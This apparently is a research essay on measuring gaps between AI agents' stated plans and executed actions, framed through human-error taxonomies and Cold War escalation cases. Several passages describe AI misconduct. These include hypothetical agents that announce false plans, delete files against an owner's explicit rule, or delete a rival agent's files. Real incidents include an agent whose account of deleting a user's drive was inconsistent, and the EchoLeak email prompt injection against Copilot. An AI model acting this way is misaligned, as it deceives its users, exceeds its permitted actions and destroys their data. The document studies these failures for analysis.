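# Measuring gaps between AI agents' stated plans and what happens when they act

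## What is compared: plan, action and outcome

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Agents also write about what they are going to do. For example, an agent about to tidy a folder may write that it will copy the files, check the copies and only then delete the originals. Often that is what happens. Sometimes the originals are deleted first, the check never happens, or every step goes to plan and the files are still lost. Measuring these differences and finding their causes requires knowing the stages between the plan and the result, because each stage can fail on its own.

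### Agents, harnesses and environments

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a folder. The *harness* is the software around the model that passes its commands to programs and returns the results. It also controls what the model sees, which tools it may call and when a run has to stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). Many engineers count the harness as part of the agent, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series of engineering posts from early 2026. When comparing plans with actions, it is useful to keep the two separate and use "agent" to mean the model as it acts. A harness can alter a command that the model wrote correctly, and it would be odd to describe that as the agent dropping its plan.

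The *environment* is whatever the commands act on, such as a file system, a website or a game. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) puts the exchange in one line:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

At step *t* the environment is in state *s*. The agent sends action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns an observation *o*. The agent receives only the observation, which may show little of what changed. For example, deleting a file changes the state but may print nothing informative. So the agent works from a guess about the state. *ACCORD* (2026), a study of how agents gather information before they act, notes that actions that change the environment, such as placing an order or deleting emails, are typically irreversible.

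The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of an agent's texts, commands and observed results in one run. The *outcome* is the state of the environment after the agent has acted and everyone has responded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

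Many agents follow ReAct, a pattern Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which written reasoning, actions and observations alternate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against reading the reasoning as the cause of the action that follows, because the loop describes an order of events and does not establish that the text explains the computation behind the action.

### From belief to outcome

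Psychologists who study people's sense of agency work with a chain of three links, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies to AI: intention, action, effect. Three are too few for a language model agent, because so much text and software stands between the first link and the last. A more useful chain has eight:

belief about the situation → reasoning → private plan → announcement → chosen action → executed action → others' responses → outcome

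A *stated plan* is what the agent writes, before acting, about what it will do and what it expects to happen as a result. The agent may write it for itself (a *private plan*) or for other parties (an *announcement*). In many runs, one text serves as both. The *chosen action* is the action the agent selects or the command it writes. The *executed action* is the one the environment carries out.

The last distinction matters because a command can be altered between the agent's text and the program that acts on it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts five hand-overs along the way, and at each one a piece of software writes the command out and another reads it. The paper defines intent as the command the agent wrote, so a badly written command that arrives unchanged counts as the model's error, but a good command that arrives damaged does not. "Intent" here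 therefore means the chosen action, which comes fairly late in the sequence from plan to outcome.

Suppose someone asks an agent to move forty old files into an archive. When the run ends, ten of the files are in neither their original location nor the archive, and no other copy exists. A failure at any of seven links could have caused this loss.

| Link | How it loses the ten files |
|---|---|
| Belief about the situation | A note from an earlier job lists ten of the files as archived already. The agent believes the note and deletes those ten. They had never arrived. |
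| Reasoning | The agent reads correctly that the copying program has finished thirty files and is still running. It concludes that the rest are as good as safe and deletes all forty originals. The program finds nothing left to copy. |
| Private plan | The agent works out that it must check the copies before deleting anything. The numbered plan it then writes has no check in it, and ten copies had failed. |
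| Announcement | The archive is short of space, so the agent plans to delete the ten largest files. It tells the owner that it will move all forty. |
| Chosen action | The plan is to move all forty. For ten of them the agent writes a delete command where the move command should stand. |
| Executed action | The agent writes one long copy command naming all forty files. Software on the way cuts it off after the thirtieth name, and no error comes back. The next command, which deletes the originals, arrives whole. |
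| Others' responses | All forty files arrive. A second agent, whose job is to keep the archive under a size limit, reacts by deleting ten of them. |

In research on human error, the first two cases would count as mistakes and the wrong command as a slip. The truncated command is a technical fault rather than the agent's error, but it also kept the plan from being carried out as meant, so *execution slip* here covers both the wrong command and the truncated one. If the first agent responded to the second by copying the files back, and the second responded by deleting more, their conflict could spiral. The outcome doesn't reveal any of these differences, because the two folders end up with the same thirty files in all seven cases.

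The remedies are different, though. A better model might not have trusted the note, but improving the model would not fix the truncated command. Reading the trajectory helps in some cases and misleads in others, because it contains the command the agent wrote and the result it received, but nothing about what happened in between. Yang and colleagues examined failures in real programming sessions and found that judging from trajectories attributed 95.1 percent of them to the model, although the path between the model and the program had caused more than half.

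A case similar to the mistaken belief example occurred in July 2025. A product manager reported that Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, had tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the move commands that followed overwrote all but one of the files. Four months later, Antigravity, another Google coding tool, set out to clear one project's cache but ran a command that deleted everything on a user's D: drive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) reproduces the command.

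The Antigravity agent then gave two explanations, which Fudzilla quotes. The first was that its command "appears to have targeted the root" of the drive, which would mean that the action it chose departed from its plan. The second was that the system had "critically mishandled" the command, which would mean that the action executed differed from the one chosen. Either could have left the drive empty, and the agent cited its logs both times, so its own account is weak evidence of which one occurred.

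### In what sense an agent intends anything

Calling a text a plan suggests that someone intends to carry it out. Whether a language model can intend anything is a large question, but measuring the gap between a plan and what happens requires answering only a small part of it.

Philosophers start from three uses of "intention", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists as intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. They disagree about how the three are related. A stated plan is closest to the first, and the account of it that has been most influential in computer science is Michael Bratman's. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he rejects the idea that an intention is just a desire plus some beliefs. He argues that people settle on plans in advance, tend not to reconsider them, and reason from the plan to the means. *A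 Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the short version that Cohen and Levesque published in 1990, that intention is "choice with commitment". *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the idea to language model agents, where the intentions become active plans and queued commands.

For measurement, an agent's intention can be defined as a written commitment, made before the act, that can be compared with its behaviour. This definition requires no view about the agent's inner states. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "belief", "preference" and "commitment" as names for things it measured, not as evidence of human-like cognition.

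The words "made before the act" are an important part of that definition. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that when list and basket disagree, the detective corrects the list and the shopper corrects the basket. A stated plan has to be like the shopper's list. But agents rewrite their plans as results come in, and a plan rewritten to match events is like the detective's list, so comparing it with those events can't show a departure. The text of the plan therefore has to be fixed early, which depends on how it is elicited and recorded.

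The thin definition leaves out, among other things, whatever the agent never wrote down, including choices it had already made when it began to write. Okcu and colleagues had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, steer through a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it pick a direction immediately. In 753 decisions, the reasoning contained an explicit commitment to a move. In more than 99% of these, the forced choice had settled before the commitment appeared in the text, typically about 500 tokens (word fragments) earlier. The text still matched the move, so a comparison of plan and action would find no gap, even though a sentence that reads like a decision may only be reporting one the model had already made.

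An agent's plan can also omit a loss that the agent expected as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example from Anscombe, in which a worker keeps pumping water into a house after learning that the water is poisoned. The worker intends to pump water and does not intend the deaths, but still poisons the inhabitants intentionally. Plans are also partial, on Bratman's account, and people fill them in as circumstances require, so an agent that adds a step its plan never mentioned has not necessarily departed from it.

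A rival approach sets aside what the agent writes and infers its goals from what it does. Its classic form is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes a record of situations and actions and finds the goal that would make those actions good choices. This avoids having to trust the agent's own account, but it requires strong assumptions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that behaviour can, in principle, identify a goal if the situation is fully observable, the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer is free to design environments and test the agent in them. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

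Optimality seems the most damaging of the four. In three of the archive cases (the false note, the deceptive announcement and the wrong command), an observer sees the agent delete ten files. An observer who assumes the agent is competent will conclude in all three cases that it wanted the files gone, but will be right in only one. The experiments have the same problem. Arghal and colleagues put a key into a grid that had no door, so the key was useless. The agent reached its goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but picked up the key in 17 percent of them. Its route doesn't show whether it had a second goal or got distracted.

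Okcu and colleagues used a version of the method that relaxes the assumption that choices are optimal. The goals they inferred predicted at best 45.2 percent of held-out moves, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. They also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall. Its behaviour suggested that it took the way to be open, but in separate questioning it had correctly reported that the way was blocked.

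*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines a more formal measure, the "intention quotient", for judging after the fact whether an autonomous system caused harm intentionally. It applies to agents in a Markov decision process, an environment described by states, actions and probabilities. Such a description rarely exists for an office file system. A more basic problem for measuring gaps is that a goal inferred from behaviour can hardly conflict with that behaviour, so the method supplies only one of the two things to compare. It may still be the best tool when an agent writes nothing, or when there is reason to think it writes to mislead.

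### A gap is not a failure

A *gap* is a difference between the stated plan and what followed, while a *failure* is an outcome that falls short of the task. People easily confuse the two because they often occur together, and most tests of agents record only failures.

Anthropic advises testers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. In its example, the model Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but got the user a better result. This is sound advice for judging whether an agent is good. It is less useful to the owner of the forty files, who approved "copy, check, delete" and then stopped watching, because a skipped check matters to that person even if all the copies happen to be fine.

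Agents often complete a task without following their stated plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then work through the task with the plan in view but not enforced. A rule-based checker tested whether the declared steps occurred in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, DeepSeek-V4 passed this check in 27.4 percent of runs and completed the task in 48.0 percent. Even if every run that passed the check also completed the task, at least about a fifth of all runs completed it without passing. For Qwen3.6, the same subtraction gives 30 percent. These figures are uncertain because the checker agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed no better with each other.

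Success can also hide a gap between the command an agent wrote and the command that arrived. *QuoteBench* (2026), a test of commands whose quotation marks tend to get lost in transit, notes that an agent's success does not show whether its first command arrived intact. The agent may have noticed the damage and tried again.

The data of Oota and colleagues also include the reverse case, in which an agent completes its plan but fails the task. Some of their runs used an executor that made the agent follow the plan one step at a time and revise the remaining steps after each one. In these runs, all three models completed every planned step in every task but still failed between 34 and 45 percent of the tasks. The perfect completion rate is partly due to the revisions, which let the plan change to fit what the agent had done. Under a second executor, which allowed no revisions, Gemma-4-26B completed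 its whole plan in 72.9 percent of tasks and succeeded in 51.5 percent, so in at least a fifth of the tasks it completed its plan and still failed.

The agent that trusted the false note in the archive example is in this position. It wrote that it would delete ten files because the archive already held them, and it deleted those ten, so its actions match its plan exactly. The outcome differs from what the agent expected, but this mismatch shows up only if the stated plan includes the expectation as well as the steps.

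## Categories from research on human error

For decades, psychologists have sorted human errors by comparing what people meant to do with what they did, and the same comparison matters for agents. Some of their categories transfer well to agents, but others depend on habit, attention or knowledge of a rule, which language models have only in a loose sense, if at all.

### Three questions about an action

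James Reason, a British psychologist, sorted errors by intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, he asks three questions in order:

1. Was there a prior intention to act? If not, the act was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the error is a *slip* or a *lapse*.
3. Did the actions achieve the desired outcome? If they went as planned and still failed, the error is probably a *mistake*, meaning that the plan itself was inadequate.

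A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a *slip*, a failure of execution. A nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late has had a *lapse*, a failure of memory. A doctor who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a *mistake*, because the doctor acted as intended but the plan was wrong. James Reason later added the *violation*, a deliberate departure from a rule.

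Reason's working definition of error, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, covers plans that fail "without the intervention of some chance agency". That excludes the truncated copy command, so Reason's slip is narrower than *execution slip*. An agent can also slip while carrying out a bad plan, and the run then contains two errors. Reason's 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes, counts failures of execution or memory even when the plan could never have worked.

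Omissions are hard to classify because they can begin at any of the four stages into which Reason divides an intended act: forming the plan, storing the intention, executing it and monitoring progress. He says this is why omissions are the most common type of error. If an agent deletes the originals without checking the copies, a reader of the trajectory can see that the check is missing, but the agent may never have planned it, may have lost track of it, or may have skipped it and then failed to notice.

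### Where slips come from

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, to find out what produces slips. In his theory, stored routines called schemas control skilled action. A person sets a top-level intention, such as driving home, which activates lower-level schemas for steering, braking and following the route. Each one starts when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. A slip can begin in forming the intention, activating the schemas or triggering them.

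Norman's first category covers slips that arise in forming the intention. For example, someone who wants to put the lid on the sugar bowl puts it on a coffee cup with the same size opening, because the intention did not specify the object precisely enough. Norman also includes *mode errors* here, in which a person misjudges the state of a device or situation. For example, someone types text into an editor that is waiting for commands, which can destroy the document.

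Activation can also go wrong when a familiar sequence takes over from the intended one, which Norman calls a *capture error*. For example, a person who had recently been playing cards counted photocopies as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King." Conversely, a routine can lose its activation too early, as when someone opens the refrigerator and forgets why.

Finally, the right routine can be active but start at the wrong moment, or never start. A runner who was counting steps planned to greet a woman ahead. When she said "Good morning", the runner answered with the step count, "Thirty-three".

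Mode errors are hard to classify as slips or mistakes. A person who makes one does what they intended but is wrong about the situation they are in. Norman counts this as a slip. Under Reason's three questions it would be a mistake, although in his own chapter he lists misread signals, such as a train driver seeing a red light as green, among the slips and lapses. The Gemini CLI agent that moved files into a folder it had failed to create is also a borderline case. Under the definitions used here it made a mistake, because its plan rested on a false belief. Any reported count of slips depends on how the people counting classified such cases.

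Some of Norman's methods are also useful for measuring these gaps. He analysed only slips that someone had written down immediately, with as much as possible of what the person had been thinking. He refused to give percentages because observers notice some errors more than others, a bias that public databases of AI incidents surely share. He also argued that an intention and an act can be compared only at the same level of detail. An agent's plan to "tidy the folder" cannot be checked against a single delete command, just as an intention to "drive home" cannot be checked against a movement of the right hand.

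### Skill, rule and knowledge

De Montfort University's *Types of Error* summarises three levels of behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished in 1983. Skill-based behaviour consists of highly practised, automatic procedures. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule. In knowledge-based behaviour, a person has to reason about the situation and work out a plan.

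Reason combined these levels with his own categories. Slips and lapses happen at the skill level, when people are doing something routine without paying attention to it. Mistakes happen at the rule and knowledge levels. In a rule-based mistake, a person may apply a good rule in a situation it doesn't fit, as when a family doctor in a flu epidemic fails to see that a feverish child has meningitis. The person may also apply a bad rule or fail to apply a good one. Knowledge-based mistakes occur in new situations, where people have no rules to apply and must improvise.

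### Violations

Reason became interested in violations after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, in which operators deliberately departed from safety procedures to finish a test. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, he describes most violations as "deliberate but non-malevolent", meaning that the person intends to break the rule but not to cause the harm.

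Some violations are routine shortcuts, such as walking across the grass in a park, and others are done for thrills. Situational violations are the most relevant to agents, because the workplace makes them hard to avoid. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were so short that the shunter could attach them only when the buffers compressed, so the job required breaking the rule. Reason calls this over-specification, meaning that the rules allow fewer actions than the task needs. Exceptional violations include jumping into a gas-filled pit to save a colleague when the training says to stay out and radio for help.

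### Preconditions, supervision and organisation

The categories so far describe one person's act. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) calls this focus the person approach and contrasts it with a system approach, which looks at the conditions people work under. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) argues that disasters come from many factors together, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". He illustrates this with a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

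Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned the idea into a checklist for aviation accidents, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has four levels, from lowest to highest: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* divides unsafe acts into skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors, and routine and exceptional violations. The preconditions include poor lighting, faulty equipment and miscommunication.

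Reason's account of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, fits HFACS well and shows what the upper levels add. The unsafe act was sailing with the bow doors open. A precondition was that the captain had no direct way of knowing whether the doors were shut. At the supervisory level, two officers had to oversee three widely spaced operations. At the organizational level, management had earlier refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge.

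Analysts who use HFACS find causes at every level. *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* found that decision errors were the most frequent unsafe act in 37 medication incidents at a hospital, with an incidence of 48 percent. Organisational processes were the leading factor at the top level, also at 48 percent.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random, when risk depends on how the system is built. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the model to argue for adding AI as another layer of protection: if a person catches 80 percent of hazards and a weak AI catches 60 percent, only 8 percent get past both. That figure holds only if the two fail independently, and the paper argues that AI fails in ways "entirely distinct" from people. If that is right, categories built for human error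 may fit AI poorly.

### Carrying the categories over to agents

In the job of moving forty files to an archive, the categories might look like this:

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Slip | It means to move a file and writes a delete command. |
| Lapse | It plans to check the copies. During the long copying job the harness shortens the record of the run, the plan drops out of the text the model receives, and the agent deletes the originals unchecked. |
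| Rule-based mistake | Its standard procedure is to delete originals once the copy command reports success. In this archive, "success" means only that copying has begun. |
| Knowledge-based mistake | It has no procedure for this archive and wrongly works out that deleted files remain recoverable. |
| Violation | The owner has forbidden deletion before a check. The agent acknowledges the rule, decides that the check is a waste of time, and deletes. |

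Much of the recent work with these taxonomies uses AI to analyze human errors. *OntoPret* (2025) uses Reason's categories to help machines tell a person's slip from a deliberate shortcut. *HelpMeOut* (2026) tests AI on monitoring people for errors, including capture errors, during household tasks. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trains language models to assign HFACS categories to accidents. Researchers have tended to write new lists of categories for the failures of AI agents, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) counts over sixty named categories in 27 papers.

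Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt this research more directly to AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Like HFACS, their framework traces an incident through a chain of causes. System factors include training and the harness, and contextual factors include the task, the tools and the available information. Closest to the incident are "cognitive errors" of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution, which they define as observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. It seems right to use "slip" in the same way, to record that an agent's command differs from its plan without implying that Norman's mechanism explains why. Norman's slips arise because practised routines run without attention, whereas the same model writes both the agent's plan and its command.

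The framework has no separate category for violations. This matters in its one case study, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot took the hidden commands for legitimate requests or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be a mistake and the second something like a violation, but both would count as cognitive errors.

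The category of lapses, or memory failures, applies to AI agents better than one might expect. An investigator with complete logs can check whether an instruction was still in the text that the model received, which is impossible with a person's memory. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) separates "Insufficient Context", where essential information is missing from the input, from "Context Miss", where the information is present but the agent overlooks it. The harness may cause the first. The second is more like human inattention, although the resemblance is little evidence of a shared mechanism.

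Rule-based mistakes have a fairly exact counterpart in agents, many of which work from written "skill" files containing procedures and examples. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined failures that these files caused. In 86 cases (68.8 percent of the confirmed functional failures), a relevant skill led the agent to carry out the task incorrectly, often because the agent treated the file's defaults as requirements. One task asked for configurable retrieval settings and model parameters. The example in the skill file showed only the retrieval settings, and the agent left out a model parameter.

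Rasmussen's levels are harder to apply to language models, because it isn't clear what would count as automatic behaviour in one, or which situations are new to a model trained on a large part of the internet. *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) draws on Reason's version of the levels to classify AI errors, but replaces them with layers for knowledge, reasoning and complexity.

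The comparison between human and agent error is loosest for habits. Reason estimated that about 40 percent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of strong habits. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. People form such habits through repetition. An agent whose model does not change between runs can't do that, but it may carry notes from one job to the next. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes how such notes can go wrong. If acting directly is right under one condition and harmful otherwise, the agent may record the action without the condition, like the bus driver's route without "single-decker only". It may also record the condition and then act outside it. In both cases the behaviour resembles a habit intrusion, although a single episode may be enough to produce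 it.

Another partial counterpart is what Reason calls perseveration, inappropriately repeating something that came before. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed. In one run, a model with half a billion parameters kept sending the same faulty command and copied the error messages into it. The paper describes this as copying from the visible text. Much larger models may not do the same.

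Violations are the most difficult category to apply, because the agent must have known a rule and chosen to break it. *NormAct* (2026), a test of whether simulated robots follow unspoken social norms, has separate labels for failing to recognise a norm and for trading it off against the task, and only the second could be a violation. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reports a case that is hard to classify as a violation because the agent's instructions conflicted. The agent acknowledged a message telling it to stand down from installing a tool, and later acted against it after reading forwarded content. But it also had instructions to be resourceful and improve the system, and nothing established which took priority. The paper calls this a "directive weighting error". The case partly resembles that of the British Rail shunters, whose rules also conflicted with their task.

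Some cases do not fit clearly into one category. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a poker-playing agent often stated a betting rule, computed the rule's inputs correctly and then made a more cautious move than the rule required. This could be a slip, a bad judgement or a decision to ignore the rule. Analysts can also disagree, as in *Trace2Skill* (2026), where two automated analysts strongly agreed about only 4 of 33 failures, mainly because one could inspect the files and the other had only the log.

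The scheme also excludes plans that an agent announces but never meant to follow, since Reason leaves out saboteurs and a liar's real plan may work perfectly. It excludes spirals too, because each party may carry out a sensible plan and the harm comes from how they react to each other.

### The objection from hindsight

Some safety researchers think the vocabulary of error is misleading. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue that attributing an error to someone is "fundamentally a social and psychological process" and not an objective, technical one. Investigators know the outcome, and this biases their judgement of the decisions that led to it. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker have made related arguments. Hollnagel holds that the same variability in how people work produces both successes and failures, so sorting actions into correct and incorrect oversimplifies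 them.

Reason accepts part of this, warning against a "false symmetry" between causes and effects, the assumption that a terrible outcome must come from a terrible blunder. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same kind of slip at the controls of a nuclear plant can contribute to a catastrophe.

The second part of the objection is that people stop investigating too early once they have labeled something an "error". In the Strasbourg air crash of 1992, the crew apparently entered 33 to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different mode and took the number as 3,300 feet per minute. They had less than a minute to notice. Other crews had made similar errors before without crashing. Woods and colleagues argue that such mode errors are also the designers' errors, because they added many modes and gave weak feedback about which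 one was active. Agents face the same risk whenever a command's effect depends on a setting they can't easily see, such as which folder they are in.

Defenders of the categories can reply that naming an error need not mean blaming anyone, as *To Err Is Human*, a National Academies Press report on medical safety, points out. They have a better reply for agents, which can write down their intentions before they act. *The Many Uses of Error* defines a slip as a mismatch between "a reportable intention and overt performance". With people, investigators usually learn the intention afterwards, from someone who knows what went wrong. If an agent's written plan is "copy, check, delete" and it skips the check, it has departed from the plan whether or not the files survive, and someone who has not seen the outcome can score the departure.

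I think this reply is strong for slips and lapses but weaker for mistakes. Researchers still have to judge whether it was unreasonable to trust the false note, and knowing about the ten lost files will influence that judgement. Hindsight can also bias the choice of cases, if researchers examine only the runs that ended badly. And a recorded plan shows little about how designers contributed to an error. It could have confirmed that the Strasbourg crew meant 3.3 degrees, but it would not have shown why the cockpit made it so easy to enter something else.

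## Inadvertent escalation: concepts and historical cases

Scholars of war developed separate terms for the escalation spirals that Reason's scheme leaves out, mostly during the Cold War, when one misread step could have started a nuclear exchange. They mainly ask whether an actor intended its action and foresaw what would follow, which is close to the question about AI agents.

### Three ways to cross a line

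*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A threshold might be a border, a type of weapon or a class of target. Thresholds are subjective, so the two sides may set them in different places, and one side may not know that the other has set one.

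RAND distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. The last column below applies them to two AI agents that share an archive.

| Kind | Did the actor mean to take the step? | Did it expect the step to escalate? | In the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Yes | Yes | One agent deletes the other's files to make it stop interfering. |
| Inadvertent | Yes | No | One agent renames a folder to tidy up. The other treats any change to that folder as an attack. |
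| Accidental | No | No | One agent means to clear its own folder, but the command arrives with the other agent's folder name in it. |

The plan and the act agree in both deliberate and inadvertent escalation, but in inadvertent escalation the actor misjudges the other side. Accidental escalation is usually a mistake in carrying out the plan. For example, in August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by accident. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

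RAND also calls escalation accidental when soldiers act deliberately but against their leaders' intent, because they misunderstood or ignored their orders. The label therefore depends on whose plan the act is compared with, since it may match the soldiers' plan but not their government's. The same ambiguity arises when one AI agent delegates work to another.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies. A threat of punishment may deter a deliberate step, but it can't deter someone who doesn't realise there is a choice to make. Preventing inadvertent escalation requires telling the other side which actions would count as escalation, and preventing accidents requires better equipment, training and control. These remedies can conflict. RAND notes that measures to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, and that reassurance meant to prevent a misunderstanding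 may encourage a deliberate attack.

Real episodes often mix kinds of escalation. For example, a government that retaliates because of a false report of an attack acts deliberately, but its response resembles an accident.

### Posen on conventional war and nuclear forces

The political scientist Barry Posen gave the best-known argument that escalation can be inadvertent even when everyone does their job well. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that the pressures of a major conventional war could drive leaders to decisions they neither intend nor wish to make. RAND summarises the mechanism. Suppose NATO and the Soviet bloc are fighting in Europe without nuclear weapons:

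1. NATO attacks Soviet air-defence radars to protect its aircraft, and hunts Soviet submarines in the Arctic.
2. Some of those radars also help to warn of a nuclear attack, and some of those submarines carry the missiles with which Moscow would retaliate.
3. Soviet leaders see their warning and their ability to retaliate eroding. They may fear that they will soon be helpless against an American first strike.
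4. They consider using nuclear weapons while they still can.

Step 3 could have happened without anyone in NATO planning it. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, calls such escalation "a natural accompaniment" of conventional warfare, as opposed to a mindless accident or a deliberate preference. Telling the other side about the danger is also hard. RAND points out that an American academic could easily publish the warning, but Soviet leaders could hardly have announced that their nuclear forces were vulnerable.

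The argument still applied after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the Pentagon acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could also degrade China's nuclear command, putting pressure on it to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, wrongly dismissing the possibility that this would bring China into the war. RAND counts this as one of the most significant cases of inadvertent escalation. China's leaders authorised their intervention, but the UN advance provoked it inadvertently. The MIT Center for International Studies reasonably argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that history has few examples of wars that began without policymakers' authorisation. However, a search for unauthorised wars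 would miss cases like Korea, where one side authorised an escalation that the other had provoked by mistake.

### Spirals and deterrence

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, explained how such steps can feed on each other. He starts from the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes to protect itself often make others less secure. Suppose a state buys weapons for defence. Its neighbour can't see the motive and buys weapons too. The first state knows it is peaceful and assumes the neighbour knows this as well, so it takes the purchases as evidence of hostility and buys more. This is the *spiral model*. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and defines one broadly as any self-reinforcing conflict process in which each side's conflict behaviour elicits more from the other.

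In the rival *deterrence model*, the opponent really is aggressive. It mistakes concessions for weakness and demands more, when firmness would have stopped it. Historians commonly use the First World War to illustrate the spiral model and the Second World War to illustrate the deterrence model. According to a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, misperception is the cause in both models, but the misperceptions are opposite. In both, a state adopts a policy that it wrongly expects to produce compliance. The failed policy is a threat in the spiral model and appeasement in the deterrence model.

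This matters for measurement because both models can produce the same visible record, in which two sides arm, threaten and finally fight. That record doesn't show whether either side wanted the fight from the start. Telling the models apart requires evidence of what each side intended and what it thought the other intended, which historians get decades later, if at all.

### 27 October 1962

The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, had blockaded the island and was considering an invasion. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, there were three separate incidents that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had planned.

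Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, to collect air samples near the North Pole and check for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The mission had nothing to do with Cuba. The northern lights blinded him, making it hard to navigate by the stars, and around noon Washington time he strayed into Soviet airspace over Chukotka. Soviet fighters took off from two bases but failed to reach him. The Americans sent up two fighters armed with nuclear warheads to guide him home. The National Security Archive (2008), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reconstructed the flight.

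The US Air Force could follow the flight by listening to Soviet air-defence communications, but it kept this ability so secret that it could not tell the pilot what it learned. It did not tell the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, until 1:41 p.m. By then the plane had left Soviet airspace and was out of fuel. Maultsby glided back to Alaska.

McGeorge Bundy (1962), Kennedy's national security adviser, noted in the *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* that Kennedy decided at four o'clock to say nothing about the flight unless the Soviets publicised it. Nikita Khrushchev raised it the next day in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, asking whether the flight was a provocation and pointing out that the plane could easily have been taken for a nuclear bomber. He also recalled an earlier U-2 that had strayed near Sakhalin that August.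 He had accepted Washington's explanation of bad weather because the weather really was bad, but he now argued that it could not have brought the plane there unless someone had ordered it to fly close by. A truthful explanation may therefore be less convincing after a second incident.

Kennedy replied the same day. The *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) records his regret and his explanation that the flight resulted from a navigational error. By then Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, in the same letter in which he complained about the plane. The plane's exit and the Soviet fighters' failure to catch it kept the incident from escalating on the 27th. Kennedy's explanation came too late to do that, though it may have helped afterwards.

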